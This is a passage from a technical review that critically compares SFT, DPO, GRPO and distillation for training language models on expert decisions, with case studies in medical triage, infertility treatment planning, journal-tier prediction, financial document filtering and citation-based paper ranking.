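The published F1 scores again make sense only if they were calculated for one class, here the messages for a medical assistant. Before training, Llama3 found 30% of the physician's messages, so its F1 score for that class could not have exceeded 0.46, but the reported score was 0.55. If the scores are for the medical assistant class, roughly 70% of the test messages needed a physician, and always answering "physician" would have been right that often. After SFT, Llama3 sent only about a quarter of all messages to a physician, and its overall accuracy was just over 50%. DPO raised its accuracy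 to about 81%, a real improvement on always answering "physician", but Mistral reached only about 72%.

If the training messages had a similar mix, the SFT models had not yet learned even the rough proportions of the physician's decisions. The length of training may have contributed. The team set it by looking for the point where the error on unseen examples levelled off, but the InstructGPT and LIMA teams had both found that a model's answers can keep improving after that point.

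DPO then trained the models further on the same 1,300 messages, so some of its benefit may have come from the extra training rather than from the method itself. Savage and colleagues did not report a run in which SFT continued for as long as DPO, which would have separated the two explanations. Rafailov and colleagues tried more SFT in their original work on summaries, and it did not help significantly.

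### Does DPO add comprehension?

Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple "word-association" reasoning, while DPO enables deeper comprehension because it also trains on negative examples. Their experiments do not test this conjecture. A test could use messages in which the alarming words are misleading, such as "My father had a heart attack last year and I'd like a routine check-up". If the conjecture is right, DPO should help more on those messages than on ordinary ones.

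The conjecture is hard to justify for triage, where each decision has only two possible labels. If an urgent message's preferred label is "urgent", the rejected label has to be "non-urgent", so naming it adds no information. The two losses are also closely related. Suppose the model puts all its probability on the two labels, and let $m$ be the logarithm of the odds it gives to the right one. The losses for one message are

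$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[m - m_{\text{ref}}]\big),$$

where $m_{\text{ref}}$ is the value of $m$ after SFT. Both fall as $m$ rises. SFT pushes hardest on the messages that the model gets wrong, whereas DPO starts with an equal push on every message. That may lead to different models, but it is not an obvious route to comprehension.

A fifth task, which appears only in the earlier version, also fits the conjecture badly. Savage and colleagues created 1,200 cases of low blood sodium that differed only in three laboratory values, and the models had to choose among three diagnoses. Both models had an F1 of 0.18 before training. Llama3 stayed at 0.18 after SFT and reached 0.27 after DPO, not a significant change, while Mistral scored 0.16 after each stage. The task depends on a few numbers, much as the infection task depends on a few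 symptoms, yet 700 training cases were not enough for SFT to teach it, so abstract criteria are not the only reason SFT fails.

On the exam questions, the rejected answers did add information, because each was one of several wrong options, which exam writers presumably choose to be tempting. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, varied the number and influence of wrong answers in training on multiple-choice questions. Plausible wrong answers had more effect than implausible ones. Training on right answers alone barely lowered the probability of the plausible wrong ones, while training on wrong answers helped the model identify them. This effect alone could explain the gain of seven or eight points.

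Wrong answers can also help without a contrastive loss such as DPO's. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning or Contrastive Learning?* (2025), a study of ranking search results by relevance, SFT kept improving as the number of wrong examples for each right one increased to 16. Contrastive training also improved with more wrong examples, but it still performed worse than SFT.

Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *MedLLM*, used DPO to train a much smaller medical model, with 0.1 billion weights, pairing the right option in each exam question with every wrong one. DPO widened the average gap between the log-probabilities of right and wrong options from 0.10 to 0.54, but accuracy rose only from 26.6% to 28.1% on MedQA and from 33.9% to 34.9% on a second set of exam questions. Guessing would score 25% on either. Rahman and colleagues conclude that DPO sharpens distinctions the model already makes and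 does not supply missing knowledge. Their model is about an eightieth of the size of Llama3 8B, so it may have had few useful distinctions to sharpen.

Whether DPO beats SFT also depends on what the pairs contrast. *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared nine versions of DPO with SFT, starting from the same 10,000 instructions. On questions about medical images, SFT raised one model's accuracy from 38.7% to 41.0%, while the DPO versions reached 39.0% to 42.0%. For a second model, SFT reached 51.9% and the DPO versions 49.6% to 53.2%.

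Kim and colleagues then built pairs around the mistakes the models made most often, for example by changing the key words in an answer and finding a similar image that did not match it. The first model's accuracy rose to 45.6%. This suggests that a hospital specialist's time may be better spent identifying a model's recurring mistakes than labelling more cases at random.

### How much expert preference the pairs contain

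In the study by Savage and colleagues, no training pair came from a physician choosing between two answers. The infection cases followed a written rule, the diagnoses came from an exam key, and language models wrote both summaries in every pair. GPT-4 wrote the preferred summaries and also graded the results, so higher ratings may be partly due to the models writing more like GPT-4. As with the teachers' comments, knowing the source of each text was enough to tell which one was preferred.

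Triage is the exception, because the labels record a physician's decisions about real patients. But one physician's labels cannot show whether a colleague would have agreed, and dropping the ambiguous messages probably removed many of the cases where judgement matters most.

Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, preserved more of the difficulty of triage by asking which of two patients' messages was more urgent. Two clinicians who judged the same 20 pairs agreed on 17. The team sorted messages into six levels of urgency and counted a pair as easy if its messages were at least four levels apart, and hard if they were fewer than two apart. After SFT, a 27-billion-parameter medical model chose correctly in 92% of easy pairs and 72% of hard pairs of real hospital messages. A triage test without ambiguous messages may therefore overstate how well a model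 would do in a clinic.

Gatto and colleagues also trained models on the same comparisons with two losses. One group learned by SFT to answer yes or no when asked whether the second message was more urgent. The other learned to score messages with the Bradley–Terry formula from which DPO is derived. The table shows the share of pairs that the models with 8 billion weights judged correctly.

| | Forum messages | Invented messages | Hospital messages |
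|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 before training | 74% | 67% | 68% |
| Qwen3 after SFT | 76% | 64% | 74% |
| Reward model before training | 66% | 68% | 67% |
| Reward model after Bradley–Terry training | 85% | 71% | 74% |

The Bradley–Terry model did much better than the SFT model on the forum messages, but only equally well on the hospital ones. It also depended less on the amount of training data. With about a third of the forum training set, it still judged 84% of pairs correctly, compared with 69% for the SFT model. The loss may not be the reason for this difference, because the reward model had already trained on 26 million preference pairs of other kinds. Among the larger models, SFT did better still on the forum messages, reaching 88%.

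A language model had inferred the urgency of the forum and hospital messages from clinicians' replies. Nurses and physicians themselves chose between the two patients only for the invented messages, so these pairs are the closest to expert preference pairs in either study. SFT lowered accuracy on them by three points, and Bradley–Terry training raised it by three. But all of the training pairs came from 30 messages and all of the test pairs from another 30, which is too few to tell whether a model learns something from clinicians' choices that it does not learn from their answers.

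### DPO from commercial providers

Savage and colleagues write that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not offer DPO, which made it harder to adapt stronger models such as GPT-4 to clinical work, and they urge commercial providers to offer it. The complaint was reasonable when the earlier version of their paper appeared in September 2024, but OpenAI already offered DPO when Savage and colleagues submitted the journal version in April 2025.

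OpenAI (2024) had launched DPO for its GPT-4o model on 17 December, under the name Preference Fine-Tuning. In the announcement, OpenAI recommended SFT where strict correctness matters and DPO for subjective qualities such as tone and style. Yet DPO helped both medical models on several tasks that included diagnosis with a known right answer, where that advice would favour SFT. OpenAI's own example was also partly about correctness. Rogo, which makes an assistant for financial analysts, used DPO to improve how its model broke down complex questions, and accuracy on Rogo's benchmark rose from 75% to over 80%.

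Microsoft extended DPO to the GPT-4.1 models in June 2025, according to *June Fine-Tuning Updates* (AliciaFrame, 2025), a post on its developer blog. In February 2026, it published a guide to using DPO on its Foundry platform (Microsoft, 2026).

OpenAI is now closing its own fine-tuning platform, for SFT as well as DPO. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives three dates:

- On 7 May 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model.
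- On 2 July 2026, it stopped new training by organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- On 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will lose the ability to start new training.

Existing fine-tuned models will keep working only until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI has scheduled the retirement of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini for 14 January 2027. A hospital that fine-tuned either model on its physicians' preferences can keep its preference pairs but will have to train another model on them.

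## Infertility treatment plans

Savage and colleagues found that DPO after SFT improved models on several clinical tasks, most of which needed only a short answer. Liu, Long and colleagues (2026) tried the same two stages on a longer task in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*. The model had to make five linked decisions about a patient and explain them. DPO slightly improved one decision and made another much worse. The team also trained the SFT model with GRPO instead of DPO, and two specialists compared the SFT and GRPO plans without knowing which model had written each.

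### Five decisions about one patient

The records come from patients at West China Second University Hospital in Chengdu between January 2020 and December 2022. The team started with 19,800 records and kept 8,201 after cleaning. For each patient, the model receives nine pieces of information: age, menstrual cycle, weight, body mass index, two hormone levels, years of infertility, an ultrasound report and a medical history. It then has to decide on:

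1. The type of infertility (primary, secondary or other).
2. The initial diagnosis, in free text, which may list several causes.
3. The treatment strategy, from 11 options. Most are forms of in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which sperm fertilise eggs in a dish, or of intracytoplasmic sperm injection (ICSI), in which a technician injects one sperm into each egg. The rest add genetic testing of the embryos.
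4. The stimulation regimen, from 12 schedules of drugs that make the ovaries produce several eggs.
5. The starting dose of gonadotropin, the hormone that stimulates the ovaries.

Choosing a regimen requires expert judgement in the sense used here, because several regimens may suit the same patient and doctors differ in which they favour. "Accuracy" in this study therefore means agreement with what one hospital's doctors charted. They charted standard IVF for 483 of the 821 test patients, so a program that always answered "standard IVF" would be right 59% of the time, which is the baseline for comparison.

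### Charted decisions with reasons added afterwards

The charts recorded decisions but not full explanations, and paying specialists to write thousands of explanations would have cost too much. So the team gave ChatGPT-4o each patient's details and charted plan and had it write reasoning that led from the details to the plan. The prompt included six example cases with reasoning that two physicians had carefully prepared. Each SFT demonstration consisted of ChatGPT-4o's reasoning followed by the charted decisions, so the model was trained on the doctors' real decisions and another model's guess at the reasons for them.

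The same team had tested this way of writing explanations on 200 cases in *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2026). Two clinicians rated the reasoning's clinical accuracy at 4.18 out of 5 when the model was given the six careful examples and 3.85 when it was given none. One explanation written without the examples recommended ordinary IVF because the man's sperm were normal, although the couple needed genetic testing, which required ICSI. But the model in that study was DeepSeek-R1, so the results are better evidence for the choice of examples than for ChatGPT-4o's explanations.

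For SFT, the team trained OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical version of Llama 3, for ten passes through 6,559 records. The developer, Saama AI Labs, had already trained the model with DPO on a dataset of ranked answers, according to its model page, *Llama3 OpenBioLLM 8B*. The "SFT" model therefore also had some preference training, though not on data from these patients.

The set for the later stage had 1,678 entries, all drawn from patients outside the test set:

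- 50 cases of two treatments that the SFT model handled badly, short-protocol IVF and a combination of IVF and ICSI.
- 628 cases from categories that the SFT model often confused.
- 1,000 cases of all kinds. In 700 of them the SFT model had made at least one mistake, and in 300 it had chosen both the charted strategy and the charted regimen.

Each DPO pair used the charted answer as the preferred one and the SFT model's own answer as the rejected one, without a clinician comparing them. In the 300 cases that the SFT model got right, both answers contained the same strategy and regimen, so training on those pairs could not teach the model how to choose either. It could only push the model away from its own wording of a plan that matched the chart. The model had also already been trained on most of the preferred answers ten times during SFT.

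### DPO against SFT on recorded decisions

The team scored each model on the 821 test patients. ChatGPT-4o judged a diagnosis a partial match if it included at least one charted cause and a full match if it included all of them.

| | SFT | SFT then DPO | SFT then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infertility type | 92.57% | 92.20% | 92.57% |
| Treatment strategy | 73.81% | 75.03% | 76.49% |
| Stimulation regimen | 63.70% | 60.90% | 62.36% |
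| Average of these three | 76.69% | 76.04% | 77.14% |
| Initial diagnosis, partial match | 87.45% | 41.29% | 89.40% |
| Initial diagnosis, full match | 16.08% | 4.63% | 20.32% |
| Average error in starting dose (international units, IU) | 43.9 | 45.1 | 44.9 |

Compared with SFT, DPO matched the charted strategy for ten more patients and the charted regimen for 23 fewer. The gain of ten could easily be chance, since even GRPO's gain of 22 was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.118). In diagnosis, DPO named at least one charted cause for 379 fewer patients, a loss far too large to be chance.

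The regimen scores overstate how well the models chose between regimens. The team also reported macro-F1, which averages the F1 score over all the regimens so that rare ones count as much as common ones. A program that named the same regimen for everyone and was right 63.7% of the time would have a macro-F1 of about 6.5%. The SFT model scored 7.75%, the DPO model 8.31% and the GRPO model 6.87%. SFT had apparently taught the model to name the most common regimen but very little about when to choose another, and neither DPO nor GRPO did much to change that.

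In a preprint with the same title, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) blame the collapse in diagnosis on long explanations, arguing that large stretches of identical text in the two answers dilute the signal from the decisions. This can't be quite right, because identical text at the start of both answers cancels in the DPO loss. Reasoning that makes the same points in different words is more of a problem, because the model can lower the loss by learning the wording, as with the teachers' comments. At the team's setting of $\beta = 0.3$, making each token of a 300-token rejected explanation 5% less likely would cut the loss to 0.010.

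Likelihood displacement, in which the preferred answers themselves become less likely, may also have contributed. Neither explanation accounts for why the diagnosis worsened so much more than the other decisions. The diagnosis was the only decision given in free text, so perhaps it could go wrong in more ways than a choice from a short list.

### A second pass through the pairs

The DPO run had made one pass through the pairs, about 190 weight updates, so the team checked whether it needed more training. They repeated the run with the same settings for two passes, and then for up to ten with early stopping, which ends training when the loss on unseen pairs stops improving.

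| | One pass | Two passes | Up to ten passes, with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infertility type | 92.2% | 72% | 53.6% |
| Treatment strategy | 75.03% | 12% | 9.4% |
| Stimulation regimen | 60.9% | 38% | 18% |
| Average error in starting dose (IU) | 45.1 | 55.5 | 58.5 |

At 12% accuracy, the model did far worse than a program that always answered "standard IVF", so it had not simply fallen back on the most common treatment. The SFT model named common treatments too often, so many rejected answers probably contained "IVF", and further training may have pushed the model away from that answer even for patients who needed it. The model may instead have stopped producing valid plans at all, which would also fit the accuracy figures.

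Early stopping did not help because it monitored the loss, which is a poor guide to the quality of a model's answers in DPO. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two similar methods to train models of 1 to 6.9 billion weights to summarise Reddit posts. DPO's loss and its accuracy at ranking pairs had little connection with how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries. When $\beta$ was low, most runs peaked within the first quarter of a pass and then got worse.

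The infertility model may also have peaked before the end of its first pass through the training data, and the halved diagnosis score could be an early sign of the collapse that followed. This is only a guess, since the early peaks occurred at low values of $\beta$ and 0.3 is fairly high. Scoring the model's actual plans about every 25 updates would have settled the question.

A model can also keep ranking answers well while its own writing becomes incoherent. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B to rank driving decisions, using a loss that averages log-probabilities over tokens and has no reference model. On unseen lists, the model gave the best answer its highest score 99.5% of the time, but nearly everything it wrote degenerated into repetitions of the fragment "textt".

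Training had shifted the model's internal states in the same direction for preferred and rejected answers. In the four collapsing runs the team examined this way, the shift lowered the log-probabilities of both kinds of answer by 15 to 65 per token but changed the gap between them by less than 3. Such a shift barely changes a loss that depends on the gap, so the shift can grow until one token displaces the rest. This happened with 14 of 17 base models. Ordinary DPO also produced a shift, but its text stayed intact even with three times the usual training, so the infertility collapse may well have another cause.

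*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) treats over-optimization as a well-known problem, in which longer DPO training can leave a model worse than it was at the start. As a remedy, it proposes training several lightweight DPO models on separate parts of the preference data and combining them pessimistically.

### A reward for four of the five decisions

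GRPO used the same cases without the rejected answers. The model wrote five plans for each patient, and each plan's score was

$$r = 0.2\,r_{\text{type}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{strategy}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{regimen}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{dose}}.$$

The type, strategy and regimen each earned credit if they matched the chart. The dose earned full credit if it was within 25 IU of the charted dose, half credit if it was within 50 IU, and none beyond that. A plan with the right type and strategy, the wrong regimen and a dose 40 IU off would score 0.2 + 0.3 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.6, regardless of the quality of its reasoning.

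GRPO had the highest average accuracy, less than half a percentage point above SFT. The F1 score fell from 0.721 to 0.687 for ICSI but rose from 0.921 to 0.934 for treatments with genetic testing. The choice of ICSI often depends on the man's semen analysis, which appeared only in the free-text history. The initial diagnosis improved even though the reward did not score it, so a part of the answer that earns no reward does not necessarily get worse.

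### Two specialists and 100 patients

Liu and colleagues then asked whether specialists would also prefer the GRPO model's plans. Two reproductive physicians, both co-authors, reviewed 100 test cases. They rated the SFT and GRPO plans from 1 to 5, then chose the best answer from those two and the charted plan. ChatGPT-4o had written the reasoning for the charted plan, and two specialists had checked and edited it, so all three answers had a similar form.

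| | SFT | GRPO | Charted plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen as best | 51.2% | 26.2% | 22.6% |
| Reasoning (out of 5) | 4.17 | 4.08 | |
| Feasibility of treatment (out of 5) | 4.21 | 4.09 | |
| Accuracy of diagnosis (out of 5) | 4.04 | 3.99 | |
| Judgements that flagged invented or irrelevant content | 18.5% | 15% | |

The paper calls this gap between automatic scores and clinicians' preferences an "alignment paradox", but the ratings are weak evidence for it. The preprint reported the differences in reasoning and feasibility as significant, with adjusted p-values of 0.048 and 0.045. For the journal version, the team reanalysed the ratings with a test better suited to five-point scales and a stricter correction, and the p-values rose to 0.07 and 0.06.

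The reviewers also agreed very little, giving the same score 41% of the time. Of all the ratings, 62.3% were 4, 23.8% were 5 and 13.8% were 3, so two people scoring at random in those proportions would agree about 46% of the time. One of the paper's measures of agreement was 0.26, which counts as fair, but it assumes that chance agreement is only 20%, as if the reviewers had used all five scores equally often. Cohen's kappa, which estimates chance agreement from the scores they actually gave, was 0.05, where 0 means no better than chance.

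The difference is much larger when reviewers choose the best answer, but most of it comes from one reviewer. In direct comparisons, that reviewer preferred SFT to GRPO 77.5% of the time and the other 54%. With 100 cases, 54% is hard to distinguish from chance. The paper also cites the decline in the automatic score for ICSI as independent support for the paradox, but this shows that GRPO's accuracy was uneven, not that clinicians disliked accurate plans.

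The reviewers' ratings did not follow the chart closely either. SFT plans with the charted dose averaged 4.23 for feasibility, and those with a different dose averaged 4.19. For GRPO, the averages were 4.07 with the charted dose and 4.10 with a different one. The reviewers may have been judging whether the whole plan made sense, as the team suggests, or the ratings may have been too noisy to show a connection. Similarly, *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* found that physicians' satisfaction with answers to real clinical questions was unrelated to the accuracy of the literature the answers cited.

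A model that experts prefer can still make serious mistakes. Of the 67 judgements that flagged invented or irrelevant content in either model's plans, the specialists later classed 10 as potentially unsafe and 55 as harmless, such as one about a made-up breast cyst. The team concludes that neither model is ready for use in a clinic.

### Rewarding the reasoning

The team attributes the reviewers' choices to GRPO's reward, which depended only on the final fields and so gave the model no incentive to keep its reasoning sound. The team did not test this by changing the reward, but Lee, Yates and colleagues (2026) did in a genetics study, *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning*. They trained models to judge how strongly published research links a gene to a disease. Expert panels had recorded both their verdicts and the types of evidence behind them.

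Rewarding only the verdict raised a 4-billion-weight Qwen model's accuracy from 4.5% to 78.2% but lowered its F1 score for identifying the evidence from 0.367 to 0.286. Rewarding both resulted in 78.6% accuracy and raised the evidence score to 0.557. This supports the explanation, though the better evidence score is unsurprising because the reward measured almost the same thing. The evidence reward also required evidence recorded by experts, which the infertility charts lacked.

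Reinforcement learning can also improve a model's reasoning in clinicians' judgement. In *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026), three clinicians compared a Qwen model's explanations before and after training on 521 questions, without knowing which were which. The model's accuracy and the clinicians' ratings both improved. Where training had turned a right answer into a wrong one, ratings of clinical accuracy fell. Each question had a single reference answer, so a wrong choice was easier to spot than a doubtful drug regimen.

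### Pairs that the reviewers might have reversed

No expert reviewed the DPO model's plans, so the study shows how DPO affected agreement with the charts but not whether clinicians would have liked the result. The specialists' review casts doubt on the pairs used for DPO, in which the charted answer was always labelled better than the SFT model's. When the two specialists compared the same kinds of answer, they preferred the SFT model's 69.3% of the time.

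The training pairs included more of the SFT model's mistakes than the review cases did, so the charted plan was probably the better one more often in the pairs than in the review. The doctor who wrote the chart may also have known things the reviewers did not, such as what the patient wanted or could afford. Even so, many of the "preferences" may have been the opposite of what a specialist would choose from the same information. DPO's poor result is therefore much stronger evidence against building pairs automatically from charts than against learning from experts' choices.

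The review produced expert preference pairs, which the DPO stage had lacked. Each time a specialist picked the best of three plans, the choice yielded two pairs, or about 400 in all. The team used them only for evaluation.

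## Research and investment judgement learned from recorded decisions

Journals and investment firms have recorded far more expert decisions than the infertility specialists made in their review, though mostly without the reasons behind them. A developer can use SFT to train a model on these verdicts alone, and the model then has no phrasing to copy because each answer consists only of the verdict.

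### One label per research idea

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models to predict the prestige of the journal that had published a research idea. A language model condensed each published article into a "pitch" of 120 to 150 words, which left out the results, the authors and the journal. Specialists sorted the journals of eight social sciences into four tiers (exceptional, strong, fair and limited), and each pitch received its journal's tier as its label. In management, the field the team studied most closely, the models trained on 4,479 pitches and were tested on 120 others, 30 from each tier, all drawn from articles published after June 2025.

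The model's whole answer was the name of a tier, so the SFT loss for a pitch $x$ was simply

$$-\log \pi_\theta(\text{tier} \mid x).$$

As in the triage task, the right label rules out the others, whereas a teacher's comment leaves the rejected alternatives unknown.

| Management pitches | Share placed in the right tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Eleven untuned models, average | 31.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the eleven | 38.8% |
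| Individual editors, average | 36.2% |
| Editors, majority vote | 41.6% |
| GPT-4.1 after SFT | 55.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano after SFT | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B after SFT | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-4B after SFT | 59.2% |

The untuned models were leading systems as of March 2026, and their prompt included written criteria for novelty and usefulness. The best-performing model has only 4 billion weights and took about an hour to train on one graphics processor.

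The comparison with editors is not entirely fair. Forty-eight editors and editorial board members rated eight pitches each, so each majority vote rested on about three opinions, and the team dropped the 31 pitches that ended in a tie. The editors judged how good an idea was, while the label recorded where the article had appeared. The models were also trained on thousands of labelled examples, whereas the editors had seen none. The editors agreed on the exact tier barely more often than chance, but somewhat better on which ideas were stronger.

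The fine-tuned models' advantage was much smaller in another experiment. Gong and colleagues showed a model two pitches at a time and asked which was better, so it did not need to know the tier boundaries. GPT-4.1 chose correctly in 84.3% of 300 pairs after fine-tuning, compared with 76.0% before. Two untuned models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 78.7% and 77.3%. Untuned models could rank ideas fairly well but did badly at assigning them to tiers. Six of the eleven never used the label "limited", and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier. SFT probably taught the models more about this benchmark's tier boundaries than about which ideas are better.

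### Topics that give the tier away

Accuracy in the other seven fields ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. The high psychology score is suspicious because many of the journals specialise. The lowest tier, "limited", includes *Psychology of Religion and Spirituality*, *Ecopsychology* and the *Journal of Reproductive and Infant Psychology*, while *Psychological Methods* is "strong". A model could guess from its topic that a pitch about prayer belongs in the lowest tier, without judging the idea.

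The economics results fit this worry. The best model's F1 score was 0.84 for "fair" and 0.85 for "limited", tiers that include journals of health economics, economic history and agriculture. It was only 0.54 for "exceptional", which consists of five general journals, and 0.59 for "strong". Subject matter offers similar clues in management, where the top tier includes the *Strategic Management Journal* and no journal in the lowest tier specialises in strategy.

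To guard against leakage, Gong and colleagues kept the test articles out of training, tested only on recent articles, and removed the journals' names. They also argue that untuned models would have done better if surface cues were enough, since those models were presumably trained on a great deal of text about journal prestige. That argument is weak, because an untuned model hasn't learned which topics go with which label in this benchmark, and SFT teaches exactly that. The team discarded a prompt that listed journals by tier because models given that prompt had matched pitches to journals by topic and style, but a fine-tuned model can do the same matching without stating it in its output.

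Shortening the pitches to 40 to 60 words removed much of their academic framing, though a short pitch still reveals its topic. GPT-4.1's score fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but GPT-4.1-nano's fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, so the smaller model had depended heavily on the longer text. The signal also lasted over time, since a Qwen3-30B model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the recent pitches, but journals' subjects change slowly too.

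When the team tested the management models on the other seven fields, GPT-4.1 averaged 37.9% and the smaller models 32% to 33%. Models that had learned to recognise good ideas in general should have done better, although standards differ between fields. A better test would compare pitches on the same topic from journals in different tiers.

The topic problem also affects Gong and colleagues' proposal that a model handle the clear cases and people review the rest. The models' most confident tenth of predictions were 94.6% accurate on average. That would save reviewers a lot of work, unless the model is most confident when the topic reveals the journal.

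### Written reasoning before the verdict

The team also trained Qwen models on the management labels with reinforcement learning, using a variant of GRPO. The model wrote out its reasoning before it named a tier, and it scored 40.3%, well below every SFT model. This is the opposite of the usual finding that reinforcement learning generalises better than SFT. Gong and colleagues suggest that editors' judgement is tacit, so putting it into words makes it worse.

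Two details of the set-up may explain part of the gap. First, the reward favoured the middle tiers, while the test gave no credit for near misses. An exact match earned a reward of 1 and a neighbouring tier earned 0.3. If all four tiers were equally likely, guessing "strong" or "fair", which have two neighbours, would earn 0.40 on average, compared with 0.325 for "exceptional" or "limited". Second, the models were scored differently. If an SFT model gave the right tier a probability of 0.5 and no other tier came close, it counted as right every time. The reinforcement learning model's score was an average over eight sampled answers, so with the same probabilities it would have been right about half the time.

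Without fine-tuning, GPT-5.5 scored slightly lower across the eight fields when it reasoned at length (31.2%) than when it answered directly (32.3%). This supports the team's view, but a model that hasn't learned where the tiers lie can't determine that by reasoning longer.

### Investors' verdicts on what to read

Reinforcement learning worked much better on investors' verdicts. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, from June 2026, describes how researchers at the investment firm Bridgewater trained a model on six document-filtering tasks. In three, the model decides whether a document is relevant, for example whether a central bank's text signals the direction of interest rates. In another, it decides whether a research document contains anything beyond recurring boilerplate and finds the last page that does. In the remaining two, it finds where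 the boilerplate begins in a document or an email.

The relevance tasks involve choices that investors make easily but struggle to explain. They considered an article on new tariffs against China relevant but not one on Donald Trump's claim to Greenland, though both mix geopolitics with finance.

Investors could explain quite a lot of their judgement, however. Untuned models averaged about 50% when the prompt only stated the task, and in the mid-70s when experts wrote fuller instructions and reframed some of the questions. In one task, the models now sorted news into "relevant and interesting", "relevant but uninteresting" and "irrelevant", because a small company's stock market listing is financial news but has little use for an investor who follows whole economies. The best prompted model reached 78.2%, just short of the 80% that Bridgewater's investors wanted.

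For training data, Bridgewater first bought labels from vendors whose staff were not experts. Models trained on them did badly, and the researchers found that many labels were wrong. Having experts redo everything would have cost too much, so they cleaned the data in three steps:

1. They trained a model on the vendors' labels.
2. They ran that model on the same documents and picked out those where its answer differed from the label.
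3. Experts relabelled only these contested documents.

This is a sensible way to spend expert time, since an example is either hard or mislabelled if a model can't reproduce its label after training on it. It works best on scattered mistakes. If the vendors made the same mistake every time, such as marking all geopolitical news as relevant, the model would learn it, its predictions would match the labels, and the experts would never see the documents.

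### The reinforcement learning recipe

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion weights. The model wrote its own reasoning instead of imitating expert prose, and received a reward for the right verdict. The researchers then made three changes. They drew each batch of training examples from a single task, rotating through the tasks. They switched to a different loss, CISPO, which limited how much any one token could affect an update. They also used a form of on-policy distillation.

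Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, from October 2025, explains the standard version of that method. A "student" model writes an answer, and a stronger "teacher" model computes how probable it would have found each of the student's tokens. The penalty on a token is

$$\log \pi_{\text{student}} - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}},$$

which is large where the student wrote something the teacher considers unlikely. Reinforcement learning usually gives one score for a whole answer. On-policy distillation gives feedback on every token, as SFT does, but on the student's own text, so the student can learn to recover from its own mistakes.

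On-policy distillation can also take less compute than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines cites results from Qwen's developers in which a model with 8 billion weights started at 55.0% on a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6% in 17,920 hours of processor time, and on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. But the method needs a teacher model that already has the skill. A human investor can't be the teacher, because the teacher has to supply a probability for every token.

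Bridgewater had no such teacher, so it used earlier versions of the model it was training. Each answer's score was

$$r = \text{reward} - \beta \cdot \text{average}\big(\log \pi_{\text{student}} - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}\big),$$

with the average taken over the answer's tokens. Training then favoured answers that scored above the mean of $r$. Take three invented answers with $\beta = 0.5$. Two are correct, with average gaps of 0.2 and 1.0, and one is wrong, with a gap of 0.1. Their scores are 0.9, 0.5 and −0.05, and the mean is 0.45. Training strongly favours the first correct answer, barely favours the second, and pushes against the wrong one. Every 20 steps the current model became the new teacher, but only if its accuracy on validation data had reached a new high.

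Averaging the gaps leaves one number per answer, so this version loses the main advantage of on-policy distillation. It works more like the penalty for drifting from a reference model, except that the reference model improves during training.

| | Average accuracy, six tasks | Average F1, three relevance tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B before training | 44.8% | 0.55 |
| GRPO alone | 73.5% | 0.89 |
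| Full recipe | 84.7% | 0.93 |
| Full recipe without one-task batches | 72.2% | 0.89 |
| Full recipe without CISPO | 74.6% | 0.91 |
| Full recipe without distillation | 72.4% | 0.88 |
| Full recipe with the untrained model as a fixed teacher | 81.6% | 0.89 |

Most of the benefit of distillation came from having any teacher, even the untrained model. Updating the teacher added about three points. Removing any one of the three changes returned accuracy to roughly the level of GRPO alone. The three drops add up to 35 points, although making all three changes together gained only 11. Either the changes work only in combination or results vary widely from run to run. A developer who copies just one of them may gain nothing.

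The later gains seem to have had less to do with investment judgement. GRPO alone had already brought F1 on the relevance tasks to 0.89, and the full recipe added only 0.04, while accuracy across all six tasks rose by 11 points. Much of that rise probably came from locating boilerplate.

The full recipe makes 29.8% fewer mistakes than the best prompted model, at less than a thirteenth of the cost per task. But the people who built the model also evaluated it, on tasks the firm chose, and Thinking Machines sells Tinker, the service they used to train it. Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, a slightly different version of the same account, credits the result to the firm's proprietary labels rather than to public financial text. That may be right, but the study did not compare the two. It also did not report an SFT run on the cleaned labels, which might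 have matched the full recipe.

### Citations as a community's verdict

Experts also judge a paper, in a sense, when they cite it. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, one with far more citations than the other. Their model, "Scientific Judge", reads both titles and abstracts, writes out its reasoning and picks one paper. They trained the model with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for picking the more cited paper and 0 otherwise. In the tests, an answer counted as correct only if the model picked the more cited paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

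| Test | Qwen3-30B before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Papers up to 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
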